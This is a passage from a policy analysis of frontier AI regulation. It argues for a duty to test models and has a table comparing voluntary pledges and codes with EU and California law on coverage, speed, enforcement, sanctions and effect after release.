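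The argument is much weaker against a duty to test. Testing takes a model off the market only if the results are bad, and a developer may lose only a few weeks. If the United States and China adopted similar tests, neither would give the other's developers much of an advantage. That is a distant prospect, but the two governments already have some of the necessary contact. They agreed in September to set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne.

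### Informal tools and law compared

Informal governance and enforcement overlap, because SB 53 makes companies' own safety frameworks binding and the EU's Code is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties. The comparison below treats them separately and is based on events up to early December 2026.

| | Informal tools | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that choose to take part; the American pledges and the Paris Call include none of the leading Chinese laboratories | Developers within the law's scope, whether or not they agree; thresholds for computing power and revenue can miss capable models |
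| Speed | A week for the first government tests of Kimi K3 | Five years from the EU's first proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models; days for the June order, which used existing powers |
| Checking | Mostly what the developer discloses, plus independent tests once the weights are public | The EU can demand documents and test models itself, if it has enough skilled staff |
| Sanctions | Bad publicity, lost partners or removal from a hosting site | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU; up to $1 million a violation in California |
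| Reach abroad | Anyone can use a public warning, and willing foreign developers can join | Strong over companies based in the country or selling there; weak over others |
| Cost to small developers | Usually low, and they can decline, though good testing is expensive | Potentially high, which is why the EU has an open-source exemption and California a revenue threshold |
| Effect after release | Warnings, corrected versions and takedowns; existing copies keep working | Orders to stop offering a model and penalties for misuse; existing copies keep working |
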